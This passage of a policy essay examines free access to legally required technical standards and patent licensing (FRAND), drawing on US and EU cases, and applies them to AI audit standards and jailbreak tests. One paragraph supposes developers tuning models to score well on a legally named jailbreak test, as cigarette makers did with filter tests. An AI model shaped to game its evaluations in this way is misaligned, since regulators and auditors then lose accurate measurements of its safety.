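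The effect on the market was the hardest factor, and the judges called it "equivocal". UpCodes' free copies could replace ASTM's paid ones, and LawNext reports that ASTM gets roughly 70% of its revenue from selling standards. But the court did not know how much of that revenue came from standards that governments had incorporated into law. ASTM had also updated nine of the ten standards, and builders who want the current editions still have to buy them.

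The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction. Working from an incomplete record, it decided that UpCodes would probably win on fair use, and it sent the case back for more evidence. It acknowledged that heavy losses at ASTM could lead to fewer new safety standards, which would also hurt the public.

### Objections to UpCodes, and the Pro Codes Act

In *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues against the ruling. It relies on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court told judges to look at what a copier does with a work and not to excuse copying merely because the copier describes a new purpose. The Alliance argues that the Third Circuit accepted UpCodes' mission statement as its purpose, even though both organisations supply the same words to the same builders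 and engineers, and UpCodes uses the free text to attract people who may later pay. The Alliance also thinks the market harm is plain, because ASTM sells subscriptions that bundle old and new standards.

The argument about substitution is strong. A builder who can read the legally required edition on UpCodes has less reason to subscribe, and a court that examines ASTM's accounts may find that it has lost money. But the Third Circuit's reasoning depended on the standards' legal force. Nobody is penalized for failing to comply with a book or film, so the Alliance goes too far when it warns that the same reasoning would excuse pirating them.

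The Alliance also noted that ROSS Intelligence, an AI company that had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries, was citing *UpCodes* in its appeal. The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in September 2026, which suggests that the judges don't read their earlier decision so broadly.

Standards bodies have also asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, under which a standard would keep its copyright after a government incorporated it into law, provided that the owner let people read it online for free. Most members of the House of Representatives voted for the bill in July 2024, but it failed because the fast procedure used for the vote requires a two-thirds majority. Supporters reintroduced it in 2025, but it was not law when the Third Circuit ruled. It might have made less difference than its sponsors hoped, because fair use is a defence for copying works that are still in copyright.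 A read-only page would be nearly as good as a copy for an auditor who only wants to learn a method, but a company that wanted to build a checklist or a search tool from the text would still need a licence or a successful fair use defence.

How much *UpCodes* would help someone who posts AI standards depends on how the law cites them. The Third Circuit dealt with named editions that had become law, but the AI laws in Illinois and California mostly avoid naming any document. Someone who posted ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies, arguing that Illinois auditors need it, would have a weaker defence than UpCodes had, because no legislature has adopted that document. California's option for accountants to follow the AICPA's standards comes closer to adoption.

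A vague law can therefore leave auditors paying for a text that a precise law would have made free to read. A precise law also makes the market question harder. An AI standard would probably be the current edition when a legislature cited it, so its owner would lose more sales than ASTM did on old editions. The Third Circuit's decisions bind only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, so courts in Illinois and California could disagree.

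### How European standards became part of the law

In *James Elliott* (2016), the first of the European cases, the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private body, because such standards form part of EU law. The Commission orders them and gives them legal effect by publishing references to them. The case arose after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floor, and the builder sued its supplier. The Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice because the dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone.

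If the standards were part of the law, it was hard to explain why people had to buy them. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards. Three covered toys, and the fourth described how to simulate wear on coated metal before measuring how much nickel it releases. The EU's chemicals regulation makes that method compulsory. CircleID's *A Landmark Standards Human Rights Judgment* (2024) puts the price of all four at nearly €1,200. The Commission refused the request, citing CEN's copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

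The Court of Justice reversed that decision on March 5, 2024. The EU's regulation on access to documents lets an institution withhold a document to protect someone's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The judges held that the rule of law creates such an interest, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

The Court also did not simply accept the official description of harmonised standards as voluntary. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) reports that the Court thought proving conformity without these standards could be "difficult, or even impossible". The AI Act gives its standards the same kind of legal effect, so the reasoning should apply to them once the Commission publishes their references.

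In its judgment, the Court didn't say whether anyone must publish the standards or only hand them over on request, or whether they remained in copyright. Alexandru Soroiu, writing for Verfassungsblog, argues that the Court's reasoning required full publication in the Official Journal and also undermined the copyright. Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money*, reads the ruling more narrowly. She distinguishes disclosing a standard on request from publishing it, and letting people read it from letting them copy it.

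The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC read the ruling narrowly. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* (2024) reports that they insisted their copyright survived, while the lawyers who won the case predicted "a full reset" of the system. That reset did not happen, and the national standards bodies instead set up platforms for access, as IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* (2026) describes.

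### The cigarette test that nobody had to publish

On April 21, 2026, the Court of Justice ruled on the case in this field that most closely resembles a paywalled AI test. A safety law required one method of measurement, a private body owned the text describing it, and a campaign group thought the method gave wrong results.

The EU's tobacco directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Laboratories must measure these with ISO methods, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air, which dilutes the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but a smoker's fingers and lips cover them.

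The campaign group, the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, runs the news site TabakNee. In the site's article *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), the foundation puts emissions in actual use at two to three times the official figures on average. The foundation is a party to the dispute, but the Dutch public health institute has twice found that the ISO method grossly underestimates what smokers inhale.

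In 2018 the foundation asked the Dutch product safety authority to make sure that filter cigarettes met the limits. The authority refused and the foundation sued. The Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice for guidance, and in 2022 the Court upheld the directive's use of the ISO methods. It also rejected the argument that the tobacco industry's part in drafting them was enough to invalidate the rule. But it held that the methods bound only manufacturers, who had access to them, and not the general public, because the EU hadn't published them in the Official Journal.

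The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that the Rotterdam court concluded from the 2022 ruling that the ISO methods were not enforceable against the foundation. The Rotterdam court also found the methods inconsistent with the directive, because they took too little account of the filter holes that a smoker blocks, and ordered the authority to decide again. The authority and several tobacco companies opposed the foundation in the appeal. The Dutch appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the foundation could avoid being bound by the ISO methods even though it had read them in the library of the Dutch standards body.

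The Court treated the right to read a method separately from whether the method is binding, and on the right to read it went further than it had in 2024. According to its *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), access to ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The foundation relied on a health rule and needed the standards to check compliance with it. When someone in that position requests the standards under the access regulation, the public interest in disclosure prevails over the standards body's intellectual property rights. The EU must bear the cost of access because it made the standards compulsory.

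The foundation lost on whether the measurement method was binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) holds that individuals who have had access to the authentic text can't use its absence from the Official Journal as a reason to have emissions measured in some other way. The foundation had read the standards, so the ISO methods applied to its case. TabakNee suggests that someone who hadn't read them might do better. That loophole should close if access becomes as general as the Court requires.

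Openness was not enough to correct a bad test in this case. The foundation could read the method, explain what was wrong with it and cite government measurements in support. TabakNee reports that the safety authority and the health ministry agreed in principle that the method was inadequate, but a court still could not use a better one. Changing the test is up to the EU's legislators, and the foundation has been arguing about it since 2018.

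An AI law that named one jailbreak test would let developers design models to score well on it, as cigarette manufacturers did with their filters, even if the test were free to read. The manufacturers always had access to the method, so keeping it from the public did not stop them. A free text would at least have let more people notice the difference between what the machine measured and what smokers inhaled.

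CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment within hours. They noted that the Court had again declined to rule on copyright, and took this as support for their present arrangements. That is fair on copyright, but it is less clear that their platforms meet the Court's description of access, particularly if a platform makes users register or prevents them from searching or printing the text.

### ISO's lawsuit and the new standardisation law

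ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, are trying to limit the effect of the 2024 judgment. After that judgment, the Commission decided to release some of their standards to people who asked for them, and in December 2024 the two bodies asked the General Court to annul the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025) sets out their arguments (case T-631/24). They contend that the 2024 judgment covered only European harmonised standards, that disclosure breaches world trade agreements, and that the Commission took their property without compensation. They also object that the Commission released the documents to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

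The case still appeared to be pending in late 2026. The cigarette judgment weakens the claim that international standards are a separate matter, at least where EU law makes them mandatory. It is somewhat favorable to ISO and the IEC financially, since the Court said the EU must bear the costs of creating access. The Court didn't say whether those costs include a standards body's lost sales.

The outcome will affect AI. Harmonised standards often copy ISO and IEC documents in whole or in part, as Soroiu notes, and the European committee working on AI has drawn on ISO's work. If ISO wins, a European auditor might be able to read a harmonised standard for free but have to buy the ISO documents it cites.

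The EU is revising Regulation 1025/2012, its general law on standards. In March, Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing of an EU advisory committee (EESC, 2026) that one aim of the revision was to implement the Court's rulings that standards should be public, free and accessible. The Commission published its proposal on October 6.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, clarify when it may issue its own common specifications, and make wider use of technical specifications from other organisations. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the text. The Court has already settled the principle of free access, but they can decide who pays and what a reader may do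 with the document. They should also ensure that the access rules cover specifications from outside bodies, which may have their own licence terms.

Access to a finished standard doesn't show readers how the committee arrived at it. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A week later, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for smaller firms to have a stronger voice in standards work. Both requests are relevant to the cigarette case, in which the companies being tested had helped write the test.

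### Who pays for the drafting

Standards bodies defend their prices by saying that the money pays the staff who run committee meetings, edit drafts, organise votes and keep old standards up to date. The experts on the committees are usually paid by their employers. According to the Copyright Alliance, ASTM gets no public money for this work and funds it largely through sales and licences. The Alliance expects fewer and worse standards if readers stop paying. This argument deserves to be taken seriously in AI, where good testing standards hardly exist yet and somebody has to pay for writing them.

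The sums at stake are probably smaller than the standards bodies imply, though the figures are poor. ASTM's 70% figure covers everything it sells, including thousands of standards that no law mentions. CEN could survive losing its income from sales of harmonised standards, which provide only about 4.6% of its financing, according to an estimate that Kanevskaia cites.

However, the national bodies that sell the standards would lose more than CEN, and the 4.6% figure doesn't show how much. These bodies also set their own prices, so the price of a standard can vary by country. Before compensating anyone, a government should ask each national body what it earns from the standards that the law cites.

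Several organisations already publish standards without charging readers. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, keeps the copyright in its standards but lets anyone download them, including a 2025 specification on the security of AI systems. High membership fees fund this. Kanevskaia warns that if CEN copied the model, consumer groups and other poorer participants, who are already scarce, might drop out.

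NIST can give away its AI Risk Management Framework because American taxpayers fund the agency, but this funding leaves the work exposed to budget cuts. IEEE waives its usual charges for a series on AI ethics, including standards on addressing ethical concerns during design and on the transparency of autonomous systems. France and the Netherlands pay their national standards bodies to release standards that national law cites.

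The French and Dutch approach seems the best fit for AI audits. The government pays for the documents it chose to make compulsory, and the standards body can still sell the rest. Soroiu reports a worry that the EU couldn't afford to compensate all the rights holders behind the standards it cites. That may be true of the whole catalogue of thousands of documents, but the AI Act needs only a small number.

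### What a small auditor would pay

The four standards in the 2024 case cost a little under €300 each. AI standards may cost more or less, but the figure is good enough for a rough estimate.

A new firm with one auditor who wants to check high-risk AI systems in Europe could spend about €4,200 on standards. The Commission's request for AI Act standards covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If there is one standard per subject, the set costs about €3,000. The auditor would probably also want four ISO/IEC documents, which add about €1,200: 42001 on AI management systems, 42006 on the bodies that certify them, 23894 on risk management and 42005 on assessing an AI system's impact.

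For an auditor who charges €1,000 a day, that is a little over four days' fees. The expense is irritating but hardly a barrier to entry, and it is small compared with the cost of computing time or insurance. It recurs because standards bodies revise their documents every few years, and it grows when following one standard requires reading another. A firm with three auditors might pay up to three times as much if each needed a separate licence.

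The same €4,200 is too much for a journalist, a student or a small charity that wants to know whether a hiring program meets the law. The Court of Justice had such people in mind when it required free access for those who rely on a protective rule. Under its rulings, the ten European standards should be free to read once the Commission publishes their references. The four ISO/IEC documents would still be for sale, unless EU law made them mandatory too. Kanevskaia notes that some ISO standards on AI have been available in a read-only form, which would reduce the bill further.

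### Software, test items, trade secrets and patents

A right to read the standard would do little for an auditor who has trouble getting the test. Fair use protects someone who already has a copy of a work. UpCodes could get ASTM's standards because ASTM sells them to anyone, but the owner of a secret set of jailbreak prompts doesn't sell it to the public. An auditor who received the prompts under licence and then posted them would break a contract and probably trade secret law as well, and fair use wouldn't be a defence to either.

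European access law has a similar limit, because it covers only documents that an EU institution holds. The Commission could release the toy standards because it had copies. If a private evaluator kept its prompts on its own computers and gave the AI Office only the scores, the office would have no prompts to release. Even if it had them, the access regulation allows an institution to withhold documents to protect the purpose of inspections and audits. The risk of contamination would make this exception easy to justify, unless the office was never going to use the prompts again.

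Unlike the test questions, a scoring rule can be made public without spoiling the test. In the cigarette case, the Court wanted the foundation to be able to check emissions against the prescribed method of measurement, and a rule that decides which answers count as dangerous is part of the method in the same sense. If an EU law prescribed a closed scoring program, a campaign group could reasonably argue that the public must be able to see how it scores. To accept that argument, a court would have to extend the rulings from a written standard to software, and the company that owned the program could reply that the law adopted only the program's results.

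Free access to a program's source code wouldn't necessarily include permission to run it. This is less of a problem for written standards, because under *Baker v. Selden* an auditor who reads one may follow its instructions.

A patent on the method would take that freedom away. Fair use is not a defence to patent infringement, and the Court of Justice has ruled only on access to the text. Anyone can download ETSI's mobile phone standards for free, but phone makers still pay large sums to the companies whose patents they use.

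## Patent disputes over required standards and the promise of fair licensing

When a rule requires a patented method, the owner can charge more than the invention alone would justify, because companies must use it to comply. To prevent this, standards bodies ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Courts enforce that promise, and in one case a judge cut the owner's demand to about a hundredth of its size. But the cases take years, and judges who value the same patents often arrive at very different prices. Most AI auditors, unlike telephone makers, can't afford to go to court over what counts as fair.

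### How a requirement raises the price of a patent

Suppose two tests measure how well a model resists jailbreaks. The free one costs an auditor $80,000 in staff time and computing. The patented one gives equally good results for $30,000, before any license fee. Its owner can charge at most $50,000 per audit, because at any higher price the auditor would use the free test.

Now a regulator requires the patented test, and a developer can't release a product worth $5 million unless its model passes. The free test no longer meets the requirement, so the patented test's saving over it no longer limits the royalty. The auditor can pass the royalty on to the developer, who would rather pay almost anything below $5 million than lose the product. The patent owner probably won't get the full $5 million, since it earns nothing if the developer gives up. But if the two sides split the difference, the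 royalty is about $2.5 million, which is 50 times the old maximum even though the invention hasn't improved.

Before a committee adopts a standard, competition from rival technologies keeps the price of each patent down. Afterwards, switching to a rival costs too much or is no longer possible, and the patent owner's leverage grows as more companies invest in the standard. Economists call this hold-up. *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2013), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes it in wireless standards.

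A FRAND promise is meant to restore the first price. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Microsoft, explained the idea with two imaginary inventors, Kevin and Bob. If the committee could have used Bob's technology instead of Kevin's, then Kevin contributed only the difference in value between the two and should be paid only for that. So in the jailbreak example, $50,000 is a ceiling, and the fair price may be much lower. If a second firm had offered a test that saved $45,000, competition would have pushed the first firm's price down to about $5,000.

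The "non-discriminatory" part of the promise matters most when the owner also sells audits. It should stop the owner from charging a friendly auditor $5,000 and a serious competitor $50,000, but it may not stop the owner's audit business from using the test for free.

Royalties also add up, a problem lawyers call royalty stacking. If five firms each hold a patent on one step of the required test and each charges $20,000, the auditor pays $100,000 for a method that saves $50,000, even though no single fee is outrageous. In the Microsoft case, at least 92 companies and other bodies owned patents essential to Wi-Fi. Motorola's expert put its demand at between 1.15% and 1.73% of the price of an Xbox. If all 92 owners had asked for the same, the royalties for Wi-Fi alone would have totaled between 106% and 159% of the console's price.

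### The complaint from patent owners

Patent owners reply that users have leverage too. A company can use a technology without paying, drag out negotiations for years and, if it loses in court, pay roughly what it would have owed anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics' *UK IPO SEP Consultation 2025* (2025) calls this "efficient infringement" and argues that limits on injunctions would encourage it. The group campaigns against more regulation of patent licensing, but a German court also took the problem seriously, calling it "reverse hold-up" in a case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which was selling 4G equipment in Germany without paying Huawei for an essential patent.

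A single dispute provides some evidence for both complaints. In 2026, courts in London and Munich valued a patent licence between Samsung and ZTE. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), the London judge declined to rely on Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital, partly because the threat of injunctions had probably inflated their rates. The Munich court added 10% to one of its figures because it thought Samsung had negotiated badly.

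Reverse hold-up seems less likely in auditing. A phone maker can ship millions of handsets before a court stops it, but an auditor sells a few engagements a year. Illinois also requires an auditor's published report to describe its methodology, so a patent owner could read the reports to find out who was using its test, unless someone had redacted the method.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which sides with patent owners, cites an estimate that only 25–40% of the patents companies declare essential to a standard really are. It argues that a compulsory database would therefore be full of irrelevant entries. But the estimate also supports the users' case, because it means that a user who pays for every declared patent is paying mostly for patents it doesn't need, and identifying those takes an engineer and a lawyer.

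### How a judge priced Motorola's patents

In October 2010 Motorola sent Microsoft two letters, one about its Wi-Fi patents and one about its patents on H.264, a standard for compressing video. In each, Motorola asked for 2.25% of the price of every product that used the patents, based on the price of the whole Xbox or computer rather than the part that handled Wi-Fi or video. Microsoft sued eleven days after the second letter, arguing that Motorola had broken its promises to the IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, to license the patents on reasonable terms.

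Judge James Robart treated Motorola's promises of fair licensing as contracts and allowed Microsoft to enforce them, even though Motorola had made them to standards bodies. That ruling would help AI auditors, few of whom have time to sit on standards committees.

Neither the IEEE nor the ITU had defined "reasonable", so the judge had to work out what the two companies would have agreed to if they had negotiated with the promise in mind. He found Murphy's comparison with the next-best technology useful in principle but hard to carry out, because taking one patent out of a standard changes the value of the others. Instead, he asked how much Motorola's patents contributed to each standard, and how much the standard mattered to Microsoft's products. He found that the Wi-Fi patents contributed little to their standard. Motorola claimed that 24 of its American patents were essential, the Xbox used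 11 of them, and the judge called those 11 "only a sliver" of the technology.

He then looked for comparable prices. A patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together for one fee, implied about 6.1 cents per Xbox. A chip maker's payments for design licences implied 3 to 4 cents. A valuation that consultants did for Motorola in 2003 implied 0.8 cents. He set the rate at 3.471 cents, which is the average of the three if the middle figure is 3.5 cents. For the video patents he set 0.555 cents.

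Motorola's expert had valued the Wi-Fi demand at $3.00 to $4.50 per Xbox after deducting what Motorola would owe for Microsoft's patents. The Xbox's entire Wi-Fi chip cost just under $3. The law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein puts Microsoft's bill at $1.8 million under the court's rates, compared with roughly $4 billion under the original offer. Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Upholds First District Court Determination of FRAND Licensing Rate* (2015) reports that a jury later found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.5 million, and that an appeals court upheld both the rates and the award.

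The trial also provided a rough before-and-after measure of hold-up. In 2003, when companies could still choose a different video format, Motorola told other patent owners that one proposed royalty was too expensive for mobile devices. It suggested 25 cents a unit, capped at $2 million a year, for all the owners to share. By the time of the trial, when H.264 was in wide use, it wanted up to $125 million a year for its own patents alone. The comparison isn't perfect, because in 2003 Motorola expected to pay royalties as well as collect them, but the increase is still striking.

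Judge Robart could compare Motorola's patents with other licences because the industry had signed many. A judge who had to price the first patented AI test would have few or no comparable licences, and so would depend more on the experts each side hired.

### Injunctions and worldwide licences

A patent owner gets most of its leverage from injunctions, which are court orders to stop using the patent. An injunction lets the owner of the jailbreak test block the $5 million product, rather than only sue for its royalty.

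The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v ZTE Corp. and ZTE Deutschland GmbH* (2015) restricts this threat. An owner that has made a FRAND promise and dominates its market may break EU competition law if it seeks an injunction before the two sides have gone through these steps:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how. The user may not know, since the 4G standard alone involved more than 4,700 patents.
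2. The user says it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that includes the royalty and explains how it calculated the figure.
4. The user replies in good faith and without stalling. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a user that is already using the patent provides security for the money, such as a bank guarantee.

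The two sides can then agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. Meanwhile, the user may keep arguing that the patent is invalid or not essential to the standard. The Court allowed this because the standards body doesn't check either point and because the user has a right to effective protection from the courts. The owner can sue for damages without following the steps.

A small auditor would benefit from the first and third steps, which require the owner to identify the patent and explain the price. The fourth step is harder because the auditor has to propose fair terms without knowing what other auditors pay. The Court itself noted that the owner is better placed to know this. The fifth step ties up cash that a new firm may not have.

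The Court's reasoning leaves a more serious gap for AI because it relied on the owner's promise, which led others to expect a licence. If legislators wrote a patented test into law without first getting such a promise, the owner could say that it had never agreed to license anyone. EU competition law restricts refusals to license only in exceptional circumstances. An auditor could argue that a legal requirement is exceptional, but would have to win that argument in a new case.

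British courts can set the price of a worldwide patent licence. Unwired Planet, an American company that had bought patents from Ericsson, sued Huawei in London in 2014. The trial judge, Colin Birss, was the first anywhere to set the fee for a worldwide licence, according to JUVE Patent's *UK Supreme Court sets new standards in global FRAND litigation*. The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld his approach in 2020. A user who infringes a valid British patent must now accept a global licence on the court's terms or face an injunction in Britain, as Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court upholds jurisdiction to set Global FRAND licence terms* (2020) explains.

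When a court sets worldwide licence terms, the parties don't have to fight the same case in each country. A single British patent on a required AI test could also lead a court to set the price a developer pays to use the test in its audits worldwide, if the patent's owner had promised to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

### Patents that the standards body didn't know about

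A standards body can't ask a company to promise fair licensing for a patent the body doesn't know about. Rambus, an American company that designs computer memory, filed its first patent application in 1990 and belonged to JEDEC, which writes standards for memory chips, from 1992 to 1996. From 1999, Rambus told chip makers that they needed licences for four technologies in JEDEC's standards. About 90% of memory production came to follow those standards.

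The Federal Trade Commission found in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC by concealing its patent interests. The following year it capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% for one generation of chips and 0.5% for the next, with both rates dropping to zero after three years.

In *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set aside the FTC's order against Rambus. The FTC couldn't show whether JEDEC, had Rambus been open about its patents, would have picked other technologies or picked the same ones and demanded a FRAND promise. The judges were willing to assume that Rambus harmed competition if its deceit kept JEDEC from picking other technologies, but not if it only allowed Rambus to avoid a FRAND promise, because a company with a lawful monopoly doesn't break antitrust law merely by using deceit to raise its price. They also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's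 disclosure rules, which an earlier court had criticised for "a staggering lack of defining details".

The judges added that high royalties tend to attract competitors. *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary on the decision, objects to this argument, and the argument does seem wrong for a technology already in a standard. A memory maker can't avoid a high royalty by switching to a cheaper feature that doesn't work with other companies' computers. An auditor would have even less choice if the law specified which test to use.

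This case matters to California because SB 813 has no patent disclosure rule for its working groups. An engineer from an AI company could recommend a test that her employer was trying to patent, and the employer could start charging once the state had adopted it. The FTC had more success against the oil company Unocal over patents on the petrol that California required, but after *Rambus* nobody should count on antitrust law to fix the problem later. A clear disclosure rule would cost almost nothing. It should cover pending applications as well as granted patents, since outsiders usually can't look up a recent application.

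### Britain, the EU and the United States in late 2026

British judges still disagree widely about how to calculate a fair price. In *Optis v Apple*, the trial judge awarded the patent owner $56.43 million, and the Court of Appeal raised that to $502 million. McDermott (2026) reports in *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* that on December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out both figures and told the High Court to start again.

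Samsung's dispute with ZTE shows how the method of valuing a patent licence determines its price. The London judge started from a licence that ZTE had given Apple in 2020 and adjusted it upwards, partly because American sanctions had put ZTE under financial pressure when it signed. His figure was $392 million. The Munich court worked from the top down. It assumed that all the cellular patents in a phone were worth 8% of an average price of $170, or $13.60, and that ZTE owned 5.7% of them, which gave about 77 cents a phone. After several adjustments, it said it would have set $640 million. WilmerHale points out that the court cited no evidence for the 8%. Assuming 4% instead would have roughly halved the result.

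British courts have somewhat strengthened the position of companies that use patented technology. According to WilmerHale, the Supreme Court has confirmed that companies seeking a licence can challenge a patent pool's rates, and British courts have been developing interim licences, which let a company keep using a patent while the price is in dispute. An interim licence would help an auditor with a deadline.

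The British government has been more cautious. In its *Consultation on Standard Essential Patents* (2025), the UK Intellectual Property Office acknowledged that disputes can take many years and several expensive trials, because courts decide whether each patent is valid and infringed before setting a price. It proposed a separate procedure to decide the price first, mainly to help smaller firms. In October 2026 the government rejected that procedure, along with compulsory disclosure of patents and limits on injunctions, according to C4IP (2026), an American group that campaigns for strong patent rights and welcomed the decision. Brachmann (2026) reports in *UK Government to Explore 'Court-Anchored' FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases* that the government does plan to look at a "court-anchored" way of setting rates, a plan C4IP also opposes.

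In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a more ambitious regulation, which would have created a public register of essential patents and required checks on samples of them. Owners and users would also have had to go through a non-binding assessment of the fair price, lasting no more than nine months, before an owner could enforce its patents in court. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Parliament, which had supported the proposal, voted that November to challenge the withdrawal in court. The steps from *Huawei v ZTE* therefore remain the main European rules, and national courts apply them differently. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Munich's FRAND Guidance Deepens Divide In SEP Framework* expect the Munich court's new guidelines to widen the differences.

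In the United States, an owner that has promised to license a patent seldom gets an injunction. The Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) that an owner who wins a patent case must still show, among other things, that money isn't an adequate remedy, which is hard to show after promising to accept it. A judge must also consider the public interest, and few judges would want to stop a safety audit that the law requires. American courts usually don't set worldwide rates unless both sides ask for one. In 2022 the Justice Department, the Patent Office and NIST withdrew their joint policy statement on patents covered by such promises and left the matter to be argued case by case.

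### Policies that ask for more than a fair price

ISO, the IEC and the ITU share a patent policy, which covers ISO/IEC standards such as 42001 and 42006. It encourages anyone who knows of a relevant patent to disclose it as early as possible. The patent's owner can then offer free licences, offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse to commit to either. If the owner refuses, the standard must not depend on the patent.

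That last rule is the policy's best feature, because the committee can still change the standard. The policy is much weaker on price, because it leaves the royalty to private negotiation and doesn't define "reasonable". It also acknowledges that the technical experts who draft standards may not know much about patents. The two co-chairs of the group that wrote H.264, for example, did little to investigate patents.

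Since 2004, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the standards behind the web, has required companies that join one of its working groups to license their essential patents for free. A member can withhold a particular patent if it says so within 150 days of the first public draft, and the group can then try to design around it. The policy can't bind a company that never joined.

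The history of H.264 suggests that some inventors will contribute good technology without royalties, though the usual objection is that they won't. Many of the standard's core innovations came from the Norwegian company Telenor, which didn't patent them and let everyone use them. Contributors can gain in other ways, for instance by getting products to market sooner because they already know the technology. A large AI developer might well give away a testing method, if only to avoid having to use a rival's. A five-person company whose only product is its test probably wouldn't, so a royalty-free policy could keep a better test out of the standard.

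China treats mandatory standards differently from voluntary ones. Under rules in force since 2014, mandatory national standards should generally not involve patents. If a patent is unavoidable and its owner refuses to license it for free or on fair terms, government agencies negotiate with the owner. The agencies must also publish the draft standard so that people have time to object. The rules require officials to deal with the patent before anyone has to comply, but they don't set a price or specify what happens if the negotiation fails.

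China's presumption against patents in mandatory standards is already relevant to AI, because its standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, is mandatory. The American audit laws contain nothing similar. American lawmakers could adopt the presumption without the rest of China's system.

### Watermarks, content credentials and model tests

There is much less evidence on AI than on telephones. Companies such as HiddenLayer hold patents, but finding out whether a required test would infringe one means comparing the patent's claims with the test's steps, and no regulator has yet named a test. The evidence therefore does not show whether the field is crowded with patents or free of them.

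The American company Digimarc has been patenting digital watermarks for images and audio since the 1990s. The earliest patents have expired, so anyone can use the methods they covered, but newer techniques designed for AI models may still be under patent. Google DeepMind released the code for its text watermark, SynthID Text, in 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence grants free use of any patents the contributors hold on the code they supplied, but it can't cover patents that belong to others.

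Content credentials, the signed records of a file's origin that C2PA specifies, could become almost compulsory if regulators treated them as the normal way to meet the marking duty in Article 50. Anyone can read the C2PA specification for free, but, as with ETSI's phone standards, using it may still require patent licences. C2PA operates through the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, which lets its projects choose their patent terms. One option follows W3C's royalty-free model, and another allows reasonable royalties. Before citing a version of C2PA, a regulator should check which terms cover it and which companies have signed them. Whichever terms apply, a company that stayed out of the group could still claim royalties later.

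### Would FRAND work for a small auditor?

A FRAND promise is better than none because it stops the patent owner from refusing to grant a license. But it doesn't set the fee, and an auditor may have to sue to find out what it is. The main cases have all taken longer than a new audit firm could comfortably wait.

| Dispute | Began | Latest major ruling | Time taken | What the ruling settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
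| FTC case against Rambus | June 2002 | April 2008 | Nearly 6 years | FTC's royalty caps set aside |
| Microsoft v. Motorola | November 2010 | July 2015 | Over 4½ years | Court's rates upheld |
| Huawei v ZTE | April 2011 | July 2015 | Over 4 years | Steps before an injunction, but no price |
| Unwired Planet v Huawei | 2014 | August 2020 | About 6 years | Worldwide licence upheld |
| Optis v Apple | 2019 | December 2026 | Over 7 years | Price still open |

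Suppose a small firm carries out five audits a year. A fair royalty for the required test would be $25,000 per audit, but the patent owner asks for $60,000. The firm overpays by $175,000 a year, or $875,000 over five years. An American patent case that goes to trial commonly costs each side more than $1 million, and the winner usually can't recover its lawyers' fees. The firm would lose money by suing even if it were certain to win. The owner can work this out too, so it has little reason to ask for less than $60,000.

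The auditor's client is in a better position, because any developer large enough to need an audit in Illinois can afford to fight a patent case. The developer could also take out the licence itself and let any auditor it hires use the test. But then the auditor could use its main tool only with the permission of the company it was auditing.

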